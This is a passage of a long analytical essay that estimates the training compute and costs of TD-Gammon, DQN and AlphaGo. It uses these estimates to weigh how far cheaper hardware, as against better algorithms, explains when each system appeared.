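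This network became TD-Gammon 1.0. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) reports the program's record against some of the world's best players. Version 1.0 lost 13 points over 51 games in late 1991, about a quarter of a point per game. Version 2.0, which had trained for much longer and also considered the opponent's possible replies before moving, lost 7 points over 38 games in 1992. Version 2.1, which had played 1.5 million training games, lost by a single point over 40 games to Bill Robertie, a former world champion. Forty games are far too few to separate closely matched players in a dice game, but experts' opinions of the program's play agreed with the score. TD-Gammon also changed how experts played. For thirty years, almost all of them had played an opening roll of 2-1, 4-1 or 5-1 by advancing a piece to a point where the opponent could easily hit it. After TD-Gammon's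 analysis favoured a different move, the old one nearly disappeared from tournaments.

### Ten trillion operations

Training the 40-unit network took two weeks on an RS/6000. Tesauro did not say which model, so the machine's speed is uncertain. The models that IBM announced in January 1992 ran at 6.5 to 30.5 million FLOP/s on the LINPACK benchmark. Two weeks is 1.2 million seconds, so at those speeds the run took between 8 and 37 trillion operations. Epoch AI lists TD-Gammon at 18 trillion, equivalent to two weeks at 15 million FLOP/s. A few years later, Tesauro and Galperin's *On-line Policy Improvement using Monte-Carlo Search* put a fast RS/6000 at about 100 million FLOP/s. That speed would raise the total to 120 trillion, which is best treated as an upper limit.

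The size of the network gives a second estimate. At 50 to 60 moves per game, 200,000 games contain about 11 million moves. The network evaluated about 20 legal choices for each move, or about 220 million positions in total. Each evaluation takes two operations per weight, or 16,000, so choosing the moves took about 3.5 trillion operations. Updating the weights after each move adds perhaps half as much, for a total of about 5 trillion.

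This count leaves out generating the legal moves and applying each neuron's fixed function, and it assumes that all games were of normal length, though the earliest were much longer. But most of the 198 inputs are zero in any position, and a program that skipped them would have needed far fewer operations. The two estimates are compatible if the program ran at between a seventh and two-thirds of the machine's benchmark speed, which is plausible for ordinary code. A reasonable figure is 10 trillion FLOP, give or take a factor of about four. The second method gives about 120 trillion FLOP for version 2.1, which trained on 1.5 million games with a network three times as large.

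If the workstation was a Model 340 and lasted two years, the two-week run cost about $360 in 1992 dollars. With computing 10,000 times cheaper, the same run would cost about four cents, provided the program could use the newer hardware efficiently. A program that plays one game at a time and updates its weights after every move would leave most of a graphics card's capacity unused.

### What 10,000 times the computing would have bought

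Tesauro observed that computing time grew with the square of the number of weights. Doubling the weights seemed to double the number of training games needed, and it also doubled the time each game took on a serial computer. The smallest network took several hours to train and the largest took two weeks.

If computing time grows with the square of the number of weights, 10,000 times as much computing allows √10,000, or 100, times as many weights. TD-Gammon's network would grow from about 8,000 weights to 800,000, and training would take 20 million games. A network that size could have one hidden layer of about 4,000 units or five of about 420 each, and most researchers would call the second deep. By this reasoning, Schmidhuber's factor of 10,000 is roughly the difference in computing between training TD-Gammon's network and training a modest deep one.

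The extrapolation is weak, though. Tesauro trained networks of only four sizes, and the two smallest, with no hidden units and with 10, both needed about 50,000 games. The proportional increase in games is therefore based on three networks and on rounded numbers. Tesauro also wasn't sure that the networks had stopped improving, and the number of games a network "needs" depends on when the experimenter stops training it. He did offer a reason to expect proportional growth: each game reveals only one or two bits of information, its result, and each weight needs perhaps four to eight bits of precision. But by that reasoning the largest network would need tens of thousands of games, and it used 200,000.

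The 80-unit network provides a rough check on the rule. It had more than 25,000 weights, about three times as many as the 40-unit network, so by the rule it should have taken more than nine times as long to train, or over four months. Tesauro reported "over a month", partly because he had trained it for only about 300,000 games at that point, half of what the rule requires. Later versions benefited from more training. It is also unclear how far the gains in strength would have continued. Each doubling of the hidden layer added roughly five percentage points against Pubeval. At that rate, a hundredfold increase in weights, or more than six doublings, would take the score above 90 percent. The luck of the dice probably makes that impossible, since even human experts win only about 75 percent of games against Gammontool.

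The rule also cannot predict what extra layers would have done. All the networks in these experiments had at most one hidden layer. In a deeper network, the training signals can fade as they pass back through the layers, and a faster machine does not prevent this. There was also no obvious reason to want more layers, because Tesauro cited a theorem that a network with one hidden layer can approximate any function if the layer is large enough.

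### Whether computing was the obstacle

Slow machines seem to have limited how well the program played. While developing Neurogammon, Tesauro had found that five or six inputs per point and colour gave better results than four, but he used four because the larger encoding took longer to simulate. He also expected substantial gains from training much larger networks on a supercomputer.

Tesauro and Galperin later used a supercomputer to improve play instead of training. Before each move, their program played out the leading candidates many times with random dice and chose the one with the best average result. A network with no hidden units had been losing half a point per game to TD-Gammon 2.1 at its most basic setting. With this method running on 32 processors, it became roughly equal to TD-Gammon at that setting. Using the same method, a network with 10 hidden units made smaller errors than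 Tesauro and Galperin estimated for the best humans, although they measured its errors against reference answers from TD-Gammon itself.

A student could repeat the leading backgammon result without unusual resources. Boyan (1992), in *Modular Neural Networks for Learning Context-Dependent Game Strategies*, confirmed Tesauro's results as part of a master's project at Cambridge over one summer. Boyan then built a version with separate networks for different phases of the game, which came second in that year's Computer Olympiad. Speech recognition needed much more computing, and slow computers were plainly holding back neural networks in that field. Boyan described a network that took about 100 hours on a supercomputer to learn to tell three consonants apart, and a larger one, for six consonants, that took several weeks.

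Pollack and Blair (1998) argued in *Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy* that backgammon was unusually easy to learn by self-play. That could explain why TD-Gammon's method did not soon master other games, even though a workstation was enough for backgammon. To test their argument, they removed temporal-difference learning. They took a network like Tesauro's, with 20 hidden units and 3,980 weights, all starting at zero. At each step they added random noise to the weights to create a challenger, which played the current champion in pairs of games with the same dice and the sides reversed. If the challenger won three games out of four, they moved the champion's weights 5 percent of the way towards the challenger's. They later required five wins out of six, then seven out of eight.

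This method, called hill-climbing, uses no gradients and does not identify which moves mattered. After 100,000 rounds, the network beat Pubeval in 40 percent of games, and the best network won 45 percent. The results depended on when the contests became stricter. Ten repeat runs on the original schedule produced only one competitive network, but all ten runs produced one when the standard rose only after challengers had begun to succeed often enough.

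Pollack and Blair credited two features of the training. First, backgammon stays undecided for a long time. While the two sides can still hit each other's pieces, each usually has between a 15 and an 85 percent chance of winning, so a move can still affect the result. In many other tasks, one early blunder makes the position hopeless, and the learner learns nothing from what follows. Second, self-play always provides an opponent of the right strength. Networks that trained against a fixed opponent, weak or strong, learned less.

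Tesauro replied that the hill-climbing networks were much weaker than his. His 20-unit network won 55.7 percent of its games against Pubeval, and he calculated that the gap between it and the hill-climbing networks was worth 400 to 550 points on the rating scale for human players, about the difference between an average player and a world-class one. He suspected that hill-climbing had found only a linear strategy, which gives each feature of the board a fixed value regardless of the rest of the position. Pubeval is also linear, and the hill-climbing networks could not match it. When Tesauro repeated the experiment, the resulting network won 41 percent of its games, and its weights were still so small that the hidden units behaved almost linearly.

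These results are easy to reconcile. Tesauro had already noticed that his networks learned linear rules first, such as that exposed pieces are bad, and that those rules alone beat a typical human beginner. Backgammon is forgiving enough for crude random search to reach roughly that level, and temporal-difference learning went further. Simulated evolution also went further. The best program it produced in *GP-Gammon* (2005) won 58 percent of 1,000 games against Pubeval, close to the score of Tesauro's 40-unit network.

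### Dice, chess and Go

Tesauro also thought that the dice in backgammon had helped, and in 1995 he gave three reasons. The dice forced the program into a wide variety of positions, whereas a program that plays itself at a game without chance may repeat a narrow set of games that never expose the flaws in its strategy. Together with the rule that pieces move only forwards, the dice ensured that even random play would eventually finish and produce a result to learn from. They also made the chance of winning change gradually between similar positions, which is easier for a network to learn than the abrupt changes between won and lost positions in a game like chess.

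Tesauro doubted that the method would transfer directly to chess or Go. The value of a piece in those games depends heavily on the pieces around it, so a linear strategy based on the raw board might play much worse than a beginner and give the network a poor starting point. The program would also need an artificial source of randomness. Neither problem is mainly about computing speed, although a faster machine would allow more games and a larger network.

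In the early 1990s, Schraudolph, Dayan and Sejnowski tried the approach on a nine-by-nine Go board in *Temporal Difference Learning of Position Evaluation in the Game of Go*. They began with a network much like Tesauro's, with 82 inputs, 40 hidden units and one output, which predicted the final margin. Go has no dice, so they had the program choose its moves partly at random, with less randomness as training went on. It needed 659,000 games of self-play to narrowly beat Wally, a weak free program. By Tesauro's rule from backgammon, a network of its size, about 3,300 weights, should have finished training after about 80,000 games, so the rule evidently does not carry over from one game to another.

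They then built the structure of Go into the network. A pattern of stones means much the same wherever it appears on the board, so they applied the same small set of weights at every location. They also built in the symmetry between the players, since swapping the colours of all the stones reverses the evaluation. A finished Go board shows who controls each point, so they got more information from each result by training the network to predict the fate of all 81 points instead of a single score. The new network had fewer than 500 weights, and it narrowly surpassed Wally after 3,000 games of self-play.

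That is about 220 times fewer games on the same task. Hardware would have taken nearly twelve years to improve that much under Schmidhuber's rule of a tenfold improvement every five years. The amount of arithmetic fell by less, because the network reused each weight at many points on the board. If it used all 500 weights at all 81 points, evaluating a position took about twelve times as many operations as before, and the total arithmetic fell about 18-fold.

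Training against stronger opponents also helped. A network that trained against Wally at first learned about as fast as one that trained against itself, then pulled ahead. After about 2,000 games, it began to adapt too closely to Wally's play and got worse against The Many Faces of Go, a commercial program. After another 1,000 games against the commercial program, the network could reliably beat it at a low playing level. More than twenty years passed before a program that combined neural networks with self-play defeated a champion on the full board.

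## Deep Q-network: Atari games on a graphics card

In 2013, DeepMind's deep Q-network (DQN) learned to play Atari games from screen pixels. Training it took roughly 280 times as many operations as training TD-Gammon's 40-unit network. The price of computing had fallen by a much larger factor since 1992, so one training run should have been affordable years earlier. But DQN needed a network with several layers, which researchers had long considered hard to train. The best evidence that faster hardware was enough to train such a network comes from Schmidhuber's own laboratory, IDSIA in Lugano, Switzerland.

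### Ordinary backpropagation on a graphics card

In 2010, most researchers who trained deep networks got around the fading error signals by either making many connections share the same weights or training the layers one at a time on unlabelled data before using backpropagation. Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010), in *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*, asked whether plain backpropagation failed in deep networks or just needed more time. A weak signal still changes the weights a little, so enough repetition might make up for its weakness.

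The team, which included Schmidhuber, trained five networks on MNIST, a standard collection of 60,000 handwritten digits for training and 10,000 for testing:

| Hidden layers | Weights | Training time | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 million | 23 hours | 0.49% |
| 3 | 3.3 million | 44 hours | 0.46% |
| 4 | 6.7 million | 67 hours | 0.41% |
| 5 | 12.1 million | 115 hours | 0.35% |
| 9 | 8.9 million | 108 hours | 0.44% |

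The best network misread 35 of the 10,000 test digits, compared with 39 for the best earlier method, which first trained its layers one at a time. The difference in accuracy is tiny, but the result showed that this first step was unnecessary. An Nvidia GTX 280 graphics card ran backpropagation about 40 times as fast as the computer's ordinary processor. Without the card, the best run would have taken about six months.

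Training the deep Q-network took more than 10<sup>15</sup> weight updates. At six operations per update, this would have taken about 13 years on a 1992 workstation like Tesauro's.

The results depended on training technique as well as hardware. Before each pass through the data, the team slightly rotated, stretched and warped the images, so that the network rarely trained on the same image twice. They credited this technique, which others had used in 2003, with preventing a network of 12 million weights from memorising the training set. The table is also weak evidence for the benefit of depth, because the first four networks grew in depth and size together. The network with nine hidden layers had more weights than the one with four but did worse.

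Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2011) make a better case for depth in *High-Performance Neural Networks for Visual Object Classification*. They used convolutional networks, in which a layer applies the same small set of weights, called a filter, at every location in the image. Error on MNIST fell from 1.02 percent with two hidden layers to 0.35 percent with seven. The seven-layer network's error was below half a percent after 17 passes through the data, while a network with four hidden layers needed 34. For the largest networks, one pass took 35 minutes on a graphics card and more than 35 hours on a conventional processor.

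The 2010 paper concluded that hardware progress "may be more important than advances in algorithms and software". Its results support this for image recognition, since an old algorithm worked on deep networks once machines were fast enough, and similar machines in 1992 were thousands of times slower. But reinforcement learning is a harder problem, because a program that learns from its own predictions has a target that changes as it learns, whereas the label on a picture of a seven is always "seven".

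### From pixels to actions

Attempts to repeat TD-Gammon's success in chess, Go and draughts had produced disappointing results. In 1997, two theorists showed that networks trained the way TD-Gammon was could diverge, with their estimates growing without limit. Parr (2025), in *DQN and Atari Games*, a set of lecture slides from Duke University, says that most of the field retreated to linear methods and focused on designing good features for them. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, wondered whether two decades of hardware improvements, combined with modern networks and learning algorithms that could handle a lot of data, would now lead to better results.

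An Atari 2600 game produces 60 frames a second, each 210 pixels high and 160 wide. DeepMind's program converted each frame to greyscale and shrank it to 84 by 84 pixels. The network received the last four frames together, since one still picture doesn't show which way a ball is moving. Its first layer had 16 filters, its second had 32, and its third had 256 ordinary neurons. The output layer had one neuron for each of the 4 to 18 actions a game allowed.

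DQN has about 680,000 weights, some 85 times as many as TD-Gammon's 40-unit network, but only four layers of them. Slow computers had ruled out a network of this size that took images as input. Schmidhuber's remark that they ruled out "very deep networks" does not really apply to DQN, because his survey reserved "very deep" for problems of depth greater than ten.

TD-Gammon knew the rules of backgammon, so it could work out the position after each legal move and estimate its value. DQN did not know the rules of any game. It therefore had to estimate directly how much future reward each action would bring, a quantity called the action's Q-value. The method, Q-learning, dates from 1989. After each action, it calculates a target for the estimate:

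**y = r + γ · max<sub>a′</sub> Q(s′, a′; θ<sup>−</sup>)**

Here r is the reward the program has just received and s′ is the situation it has reached. The program uses the weights θ<sup>−</sup> to calculate an estimate for every action a′ available there, and takes the highest estimate. The discount γ makes later rewards count for less. Training then changes the current weights θ to reduce the squared difference between the target and the original estimate, **(y − Q(s, a; θ))²**.

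Suppose the program is playing Breakout, in which a paddle bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. It estimates that moving left is worth 5.5. It moves left, breaks a brick and receives a reward of 1. In the new situation, it estimates that the best next action is worth 5. With a discount of 0.99, the target is 1 + 0.99 × 5, or 5.95, so the program raises its estimate for moving left. TD-Gammon also used later predictions to correct earlier ones.

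The program chose an action on every fourth frame in most games and repeated it in between. It discounted future rewards by a factor of 0.99 per decision, so a reward 100 decisions away, or about seven seconds of play, counted for 37 percent of its value. The program began by acting entirely at random to discover which actions worked, and reduced the share of random actions to 10 percent over the first million frames.

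The 2013 tests used the same network design and almost the same settings for all seven games. DQN scored higher than earlier learning programs in every game, even though those programs used hand-designed visual features. In Breakout it averaged 168 points, against 6 for the best earlier program and 31 for an expert human. It also beat the human at Enduro and Pong. But in Seaquest it scored 1,705 points to the human's 28,010, and it was far behind in Q*bert and Space Invaders. Mnih and colleagues attributed this to the longer plans these games require.

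A revised DQN in 2015 trained on 49 games for 200 million frames each. In *Human-Level Control Without Server-Grade Hardware*, Daley and Amato (2021) report that it reached human level in 29 of them, meaning it scored at least 75 percent of the way from a random player's score to a human's.

### Replay and the target network

Plain Q-learning trains on each experience once, as it happens, and then discards it. That works badly with a large network. Consecutive frames look almost identical, so the network trains on thousands of similar examples in a row. The program's choices also determine what it sees next. If it comes to prefer moving left, most of its new examples will come from the left of the screen, and these can reinforce the preference or make its estimates diverge.

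DQN instead kept a record of its last million frames. At each training step it drew 32 stored experiences at random and learned from those. This method, called experience replay, mixes old and new situations and lets the program learn from each experience several times.

The 2015 version added another safeguard. In the formula above, the network helps to calculate its own target. Because successive screens look alike, raising the estimate for one tends to raise the estimate for the next, which raises the target again. To slow this loop, DeepMind calculated the targets with a separate copy of the network, called the target network. Its weights θ<sup>−</sup> stayed fixed for 10,000 steps at a time and were then replaced with the current weights. The 2013 version had used the current weights throughout.

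DeepMind measured how much the two devices mattered by removing them. Parr reproduces its scores for five games, and Daley and Amato list the scores of random and human players for comparison:

| Game | Random play | Neither | Target network only | Replay only | Both | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 2 | 3 | 10 | 241 | 317 | 32 |
| Enduro | 0 | 29 | 142 | 831 | 1,006 | 310 |
| River Raid | 1,339 | 1,453 | 2,868 | 4,103 | 7,447 | 13,513 |
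| Seaquest | 68 | 276 | 1,003 | 823 | 2,894 | 20,182 |
| Space Invaders | 148 | 302 | 373 | 826 | 1,089 | 1,652 |

With neither device, the same kind of network barely beat random play at Breakout and River Raid. A faster computer would have produced the same poor scores sooner. These tests do not rule out that using it to train for longer would have helped, but nothing guaranteed that the estimates would settle. The table is therefore good evidence that TD-Gammon's method needed more than extra layers and faster chips.

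However, experience replay predated DQN. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) traces it to work that Long-Ji Lin published in 1992, the year of TD-Gammon. Lin had combined it with Q-learning and a small neural network, but the inputs were a few numbers instead of an image. Convolutional networks also existed by 1989. Of DQN's main parts, only the target network was missing in 1992, and the 2013 version did not use one. Parr concludes that "surprisingly little" changed between the two programs, which is close to Schmidhuber's view that deep reinforcement learning is mostly an old method with a deeper network.

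Replay is a better algorithm, but using it at DQN's scale also depended on cheap hardware. DQN trained on 32 stored examples for every new one in 2013 and on an average of eight in 2015, so most of the arithmetic was spent on old experience. Storing a million frames of 84 by 84 pixels, at one byte per pixel, takes about seven billion bytes, more than any workstation could hold in memory in 1992, when replay was introduced.

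It may not even be necessary. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) mentions later "streaming" methods that do without it. These are also new algorithms, so they don't show that plain Q-learning would work without it.

Even with both safeguards, training remained erratic. According to *Implementing the Deep Q-Network* (2017), a program that averages over 400 points in Breakout may average only about 200 after another round of training, because the network forgets what it had learned. DeepMind therefore saved the best version during training.

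### Three quadrillion operations

Epoch AI estimates that the 2013 DQN took 2.8 × 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP to train. This estimate can be checked by counting operations from the network's layout. Evaluating one set of four frames takes about six million operations. Learning from it takes three times as many, and calculating the target takes another six million, so an update on 32 examples takes about 760 million operations.

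DQN trained on 10 million frames. If that number includes skipped frames, DQN made 2.5 million decisions, with one update after each, for a total of 1.9 × 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP. If the number includes only the frames on which DQN chose an action, the total is four times as large. Epoch AI's figure lies between these two totals and evidently covers one game, not all seven.

Mnih and colleagues reported that 50,000 updates took roughly 30 minutes, so training on one game took about one to four days. The program performed about 21 billion operations a second, about 1,400 times the benchmark speed of the IBM workstation but only about half a percent of the peak speed of a good 2013 graphics card. Each batch had only 32 examples, and the card sat idle while the game advanced. The program trained on at least 46 hours of play, whereas the human expert had practised each game for about two hours.

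By the standards of 2013 this was a small run:

| System | Year | Training compute (FLOP) | Compared with DQN |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD-Gammon, 40 hidden units | 1992 | 10<sup>13</sup> | 1/280 |
| Image classifier, University of Bonn | 2010 | 1.5 × 10<sup>15</sup> | about half |
| **DQN** | 2013 | 2.8 × 10<sup>15</sup> | 1 |
| Committee of digit-recognition networks, IDSIA | 2011 | 5.2 × 10<sup>16</sup> | 19 times |
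| AlexNet image classifier | 2012 | 4.7 × 10<sup>17</sup> | 170 times |
| DistBelief language model | 2013 | 2.6 × 10<sup>18</sup> | 930 times |

The TD-Gammon figure is uncertain by a factor of about four. DQN used only about 23 times as much computing as the later TD-Gammon 2.1.

In *Learning to Play*, a textbook on reinforcement learning in games, Plaat (2020) credits hardware for DQN. According to Plaat, researchers considered neural networks too slow and too inaccurate for games, and many students had confirmed this in their theses, until "GPU power allowed the use of a simple neural net" in 2013. That date is hard to explain by hardware alone, because university groups were already doing runs about the size of DQN's in 2010, and IDSIA did much larger ones in 2011. AlexNet's success in 2012 had persuaded many researchers that deep networks were worth trying, and Mnih and colleagues cited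 such results as their motivation. They also had a new test bed, the Arcade Learning Environment, which put dozens of Atari games behind one software interface.

### Atari on a 1992 workstation

At its full benchmark speed of 15 million FLOP/s, Tesauro's workstation would have needed 187 million seconds, or nearly six years, to do DQN's 2.8 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations. TD-Gammon seems to have run at between a seventh and two-thirds of that speed, at which DQN would have taken roughly nine to forty years. The lower end of that range is more likely, because the repetitive arithmetic of a convolutional network probably suits such a machine better than backgammon did.

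Finishing in two weeks, as TD-Gammon did, would have taken about 155 workstations. At the Model 340's list price of $18,895, they would have cost $2.9 million. If a laboratory used them for two years, the two-week run would account for about $56,000 of that. The purchase price was well beyond one researcher's budget, but a large company that wanted the result could have paid it.

In practice, 155 workstations could not have shared the work so neatly. Each update depends on the one before, and to finish in two weeks they would have had to make two or three updates every second. After each update, the machines would have had to exchange changes to 680,000 weights, which at four bytes each come to 2.7 million bytes. An ordinary office network of the time carried at most about 1.25 million bytes a second, so sending a single copy would have taken over two seconds. In 2010, Cireşan and colleagues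 still gave communication delays as a reason not to train on clusters of computers. Researchers in 1992 would have needed a purpose-built parallel computer, or a version of the algorithm in which the machines exchanged results less often.

Running the games would have been the easy part. The Atari console had a 1.2 MHz processor and 128 bytes of working memory. A 33 MHz workstation has about 28 clock cycles for each of the console's, which is probably enough to emulate it at close to its normal speed. At that speed, ten million frames take 46 hours, about a thousandth of the six years the network would have needed. On modern hardware, too, a step of the game takes much less computing than a decision by the network. Atari differs in this respect from tasks whose simulators need a lot of computing.

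The failed runs would have cost far more. One run on each of the seven games comes to 41 workstation-years, and researchers rarely find good settings for a new method on the first try. DeepMind has not published how many attempts it made, but work at IDSIA gives some idea of how often researchers repeat a run. Cireşan and colleagues trained one image network 100 times from different random starting weights, and the error ranged from 1.7 to 3.7 percent. A hundred single-game runs of DQN would have taken about 590 workstation-years, worth $5.6 million in 1992 dollars.

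Whether hardware explains the date of DQN depends largely on how many training runs its development took. Tesauro's budget was two weeks on one workstation. If computing became ten times cheaper every five years, as in Schmidhuber's rule, one DQN run, with 280 times as many operations, would have fitted that budget in about 2004. A hundred runs would have fitted it in 2014, almost exactly when DQN appeared. The 2014 date overstates the role of hardware, since Tesauro also trained more than one network and DeepMind had more money than a single researcher. The 2004 date understates it, because it assumes that someone then would have known which settings to use. My best estimate is that hardware made DQN feasible in the late 2000s, which leaves several years to be explained by better methods and new interest in neural networks.

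### What the same result cost later

The full 2015 experiment was larger, using 200 million frames for each of 49 games. That is 39 days of continuous play per game, or more than five years in total. Dorner (2021), in *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency*, gives the original training time as nine and a half days.

By 2021, Daley and Amato could do a run of the same length in nine hours on a desktop computer with one Nvidia GTX 1080, a graphics card from 2016. Their optimised version of the standard program took 25 hours on the same computer. Newer hardware and more efficient code therefore made the run nine times faster than the original, and reorganising the work made it another 2.8 times faster.

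In the standard program, the processor runs the game while the graphics card waits, and then the card trains the network while the processor waits. Daley and Amato used the target network to choose the actions, so that the processor could keep running the game while the card trained the main network. They also ran eight copies of the game at once and had the card evaluate all eight screens together. Running eight copies without the other changes cut the time only to 17 hours, because the copies competed for the card. None of the changes altered the amount of arithmetic. They estimated these times by running a fiftieth of the full length and multiplying by 50.

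The faster program reached human level in 33 of the 49 games, four more than the original. With only one run per game, that difference could be luck.

If such a desktop costs $2,000 and lasts two years, nine hours of use cost about a dollar. The same number of updates, even with the smaller network of 2013, would have taken 20 years on a Model 340 and used up about $190,000 worth of workstations. The cost ratio of about 190,000 is well above Schmidhuber's 10,000, as expected given five more years of progress and work that suits a graphics card.

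Better algorithms have also reduced the amount of play a program needs to reach a given score. Dorner used published training curves to find how many frames each new method needed to match DQN's median score across 57 games. The lowest number of frames halved about every 11 months. When Dorner used stronger programs than DQN as the standard, the halving time ranged from 10 to 18 months. With a halving time of 18 months, sample efficiency improves tenfold every five years, the same pace as Schmidhuber's rule for hardware. With a halving time of 10 months, it improves tenfold in less than three years.

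These rates cover a short period of uneven progress. There was almost no progress in 2016, and nobody had beaten the 2018 record on the full set of games when Dorner wrote. The rates are also based on frames rather than arithmetic operations, so they do not show how quickly training compute fell.

Most leading projects used the cheaper computing to have their programs play each game for longer. The largest number of frames per game rose 450-fold in about five years, from 200 million to 90 billion, which is 48 years of play. In 2019, DeepMind's MuZero processed 20 billion frames in 12 hours, 1,900 times as many per second as DQN, but it used tens of Google's TPU chips. The best median score doubled every 23 months when programs were limited to 200 million frames per game, and every 12 months without that limit. Dorner infers from this difference that extra experience accounted for roughly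 half of the progress.

Cheaper computing did not help with some games. In Montezuma's Revenge, a player has to complete a long series of correct moves before earning any points, and a program that explores by pressing buttons at random almost never does. DQN scored zero in 2015 after 200 million frames, and Daley and Amato's faster version also scored zero in 2021.

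## AlphaGo and its successors: Go on specialised chips

In October 2015, DeepMind's AlphaGo became the first program to beat a professional Go player on the full board. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started with only the rules and reached a much higher level in 2017 by playing against itself. Training it took roughly 100 million times as many operations as training DQN. Nearly all of those operations went into playing the self-play games. Published figures for the run differ more than 200-fold because some exclude the games.

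### Why the methods of chess failed

IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 by searching very fast. It examined 200 million positions a second and typically looked 12 moves ahead, according to *Cracking Go* (IEEE Spectrum, 2007) by Feng-hsiung Hsu, one of its creators. Deep Blue scored each position by adding up standard values for the pieces and adjusting for other features. Hsu thought the scores were probably no better than a middling amateur's judgement, but the depth of the search made up for that. Each extra move of lookahead made such programs 200 to 300 rating points stronger, so faster hardware reliably improved their play.

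Go is harder to search than chess. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) gives figures of about 35 legal moves per position and 80 moves per game for chess, and about 250 and 150 for Go. Looking two moves ahead therefore produces about 1,200 positions in chess and 62,500 in Go.

Go positions are also harder to score. Players compete to surround territory, and a group of stones that cannot avoid capture is worth nothing to its owner. Counting stones is therefore useless until the program has determined which groups will survive. Hsu estimated that working this out for one group could require searching 1,000 to a million positions. A typical game may have more than ten such groups on the board at once, and whether one survives can depend on its neighbours.

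### Judging a position by random games

Monte Carlo tree search, introduced in 2006, avoided the scoring problem. *Go-bot, go* (Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto, 2014) describes its simplest form. The program plays random legal moves for both sides from the current position until the game ends, records the winner, and repeats this thousands of times. The position's score is the share of these games that a player wins, so the program needs no knowledge of Go beyond the rules. Tesauro and Galperin had used random games in a similar way to improve backgammon play.

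The "tree" is the program's record of the positions it has tried, with the number of visits to each and the average result. In later simulations, the program mostly follows the moves that have done best so far, but sometimes tries neglected ones. It therefore spends most of its time on a few promising lines of play. With unlimited simulations, the search would converge on perfect play.

Plaat recalls that the method shocked researchers trained to check every move, because it deliberately skipped most of them and still played Go much better. Progress then stalled at the level of strong amateurs. Pachi, the strongest open-source program when AlphaGo appeared, ran 100,000 simulations per move and was ranked 2 dan amateur.

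Neural networks had begun to help Go programs before AlphaGo. According to the Chessprogramming Wiki, Chris Maddison, Aja Huang, Ilya Sutskever and David Silver trained a 12-layer network to choose moves in 2014. Without any search, the network matched a program that simulated a million positions per move.

### AlphaGo's policy and value networks

AlphaGo used one kind of network to decide which moves to examine and another to score the resulting positions. DeepMind trained them in three stages.

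AlphaGo began with a policy network, which takes a board position and gives a probability for every legal move. The network had 13 layers and learned from 30 million positions in games between people on an internet server. It predicted the human player's move 57 percent of the time, compared with 44 percent for the best earlier program.

DeepMind then used reinforcement learning to improve a copy of the network by having it play against earlier versions of itself. After each game, training made the winner's moves more likely and the loser's less likely. The improved network won more than 80 percent of its games against the original. Without looking ahead, it also won 85 percent of its games against the Go program Pachi.

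Finally, DeepMind trained a value network to estimate the probability of winning from a given position. When trained on complete human games, the network memorised their results, because successive positions differ by only one stone and share the same winner. DeepMind therefore had the improved policy network play 30 million new games against itself, and trained the value network on one position from each. The resulting value network was nearly as accurate as playing out many games with the policy network, and used 15,000 times less computation.

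The search combined the networks. At each position in a simulation, AlphaGo chose the move with the highest total of two terms:

**score of a move = Q + c · P / (1 + N)**

Q is the average result of earlier simulations that played the move. The second term is an exploration bonus, in which P is the policy network's probability for the move, N is the number of times the search has tried it, and c sets the size of the bonus. A move that the policy network rates highly gets a large bonus at first. After nine visits the bonus has fallen to a tenth of its initial size, and whether the search keeps choosing the move depends mainly on Q. At the end of each simulated line, AlphaGo averaged the value network's estimate with the result of one quick game that a much simpler policy played to the finish. After the search, AlphaGo played the most visited move.

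Reinforcement learning contributed less to AlphaGo than the program's reputation suggests. The search worked better with the policy network trained on human moves than with the stronger one trained by self-play, probably because people consider a wider range of good moves. Self-play was useful mainly for generating the value network's training data. On 50 GPUs, training took about three weeks for human moves, one day for reinforcement learning and one week for the value network.

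With 13 layers, the policy network was also the first in this history to count as "very deep" by Schmidhuber's definition.

### Strength on one machine and on many

The single-machine version of AlphaGo used 48 conventional processors and 8 GPUs. It won 494 of 495 games against other programs. When it gave Crazy Stone, one of the best commercial programs, four free moves at the start, it still won 77 percent of their games. A version spread over 1,202 processors and 176 GPUs won 77 percent of its games against the single machine. DeepMind beat the European champion, Fan Hui, by five games to none with this larger version. Fan Hui won two of five informal games played at a faster pace.

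For the match against Lee Sedol in March 2016, DeepMind improved the program and moved it to 48 TPUs, Google's chips for neural networks. AlphaGo won four games to one. By January 2017, a version called AlphaGo Master had won all 60 of its online games against leading professionals, running on a single machine with four TPUs.

Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, compared the versions at five seconds per move. They used the Elo scale, on which a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four:

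| Version | Hardware in play | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan, October 2015 | 176 GPUs | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee, March 2016 | 48 TPUs | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master, January 2017 | 4 TPUs | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero after 40 days of training, 2017 | 4 TPUs | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network without search | one evaluation per move | 3,055 |

### AlphaGo Zero's training on its own searches

AlphaGo Zero used no human games. It replaced the separate policy and value networks with a single network that produced both move probabilities and an estimate of the game's result. The network started with random weights and played both sides of each game, running 1,600 search simulations before every move.

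The search usually finds better moves than the network suggests by itself, so its conclusions can serve as training examples. Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 40 percent and move B 30 percent. The search then visits B 1,000 times out of 1,600 and A only 300 times. Training raises the network's probability for B towards 62.5 percent and lowers A's towards 19 percent. In the next game, the search starts from these better suggestions and can look further down the good lines. When the game ends, training also moves v towards the actual result z, which is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The full rule is to minimise

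**(z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²**

where π is the list of search probabilities and θ the list of weights. The last term discourages large weights, which helps to prevent memorisation.

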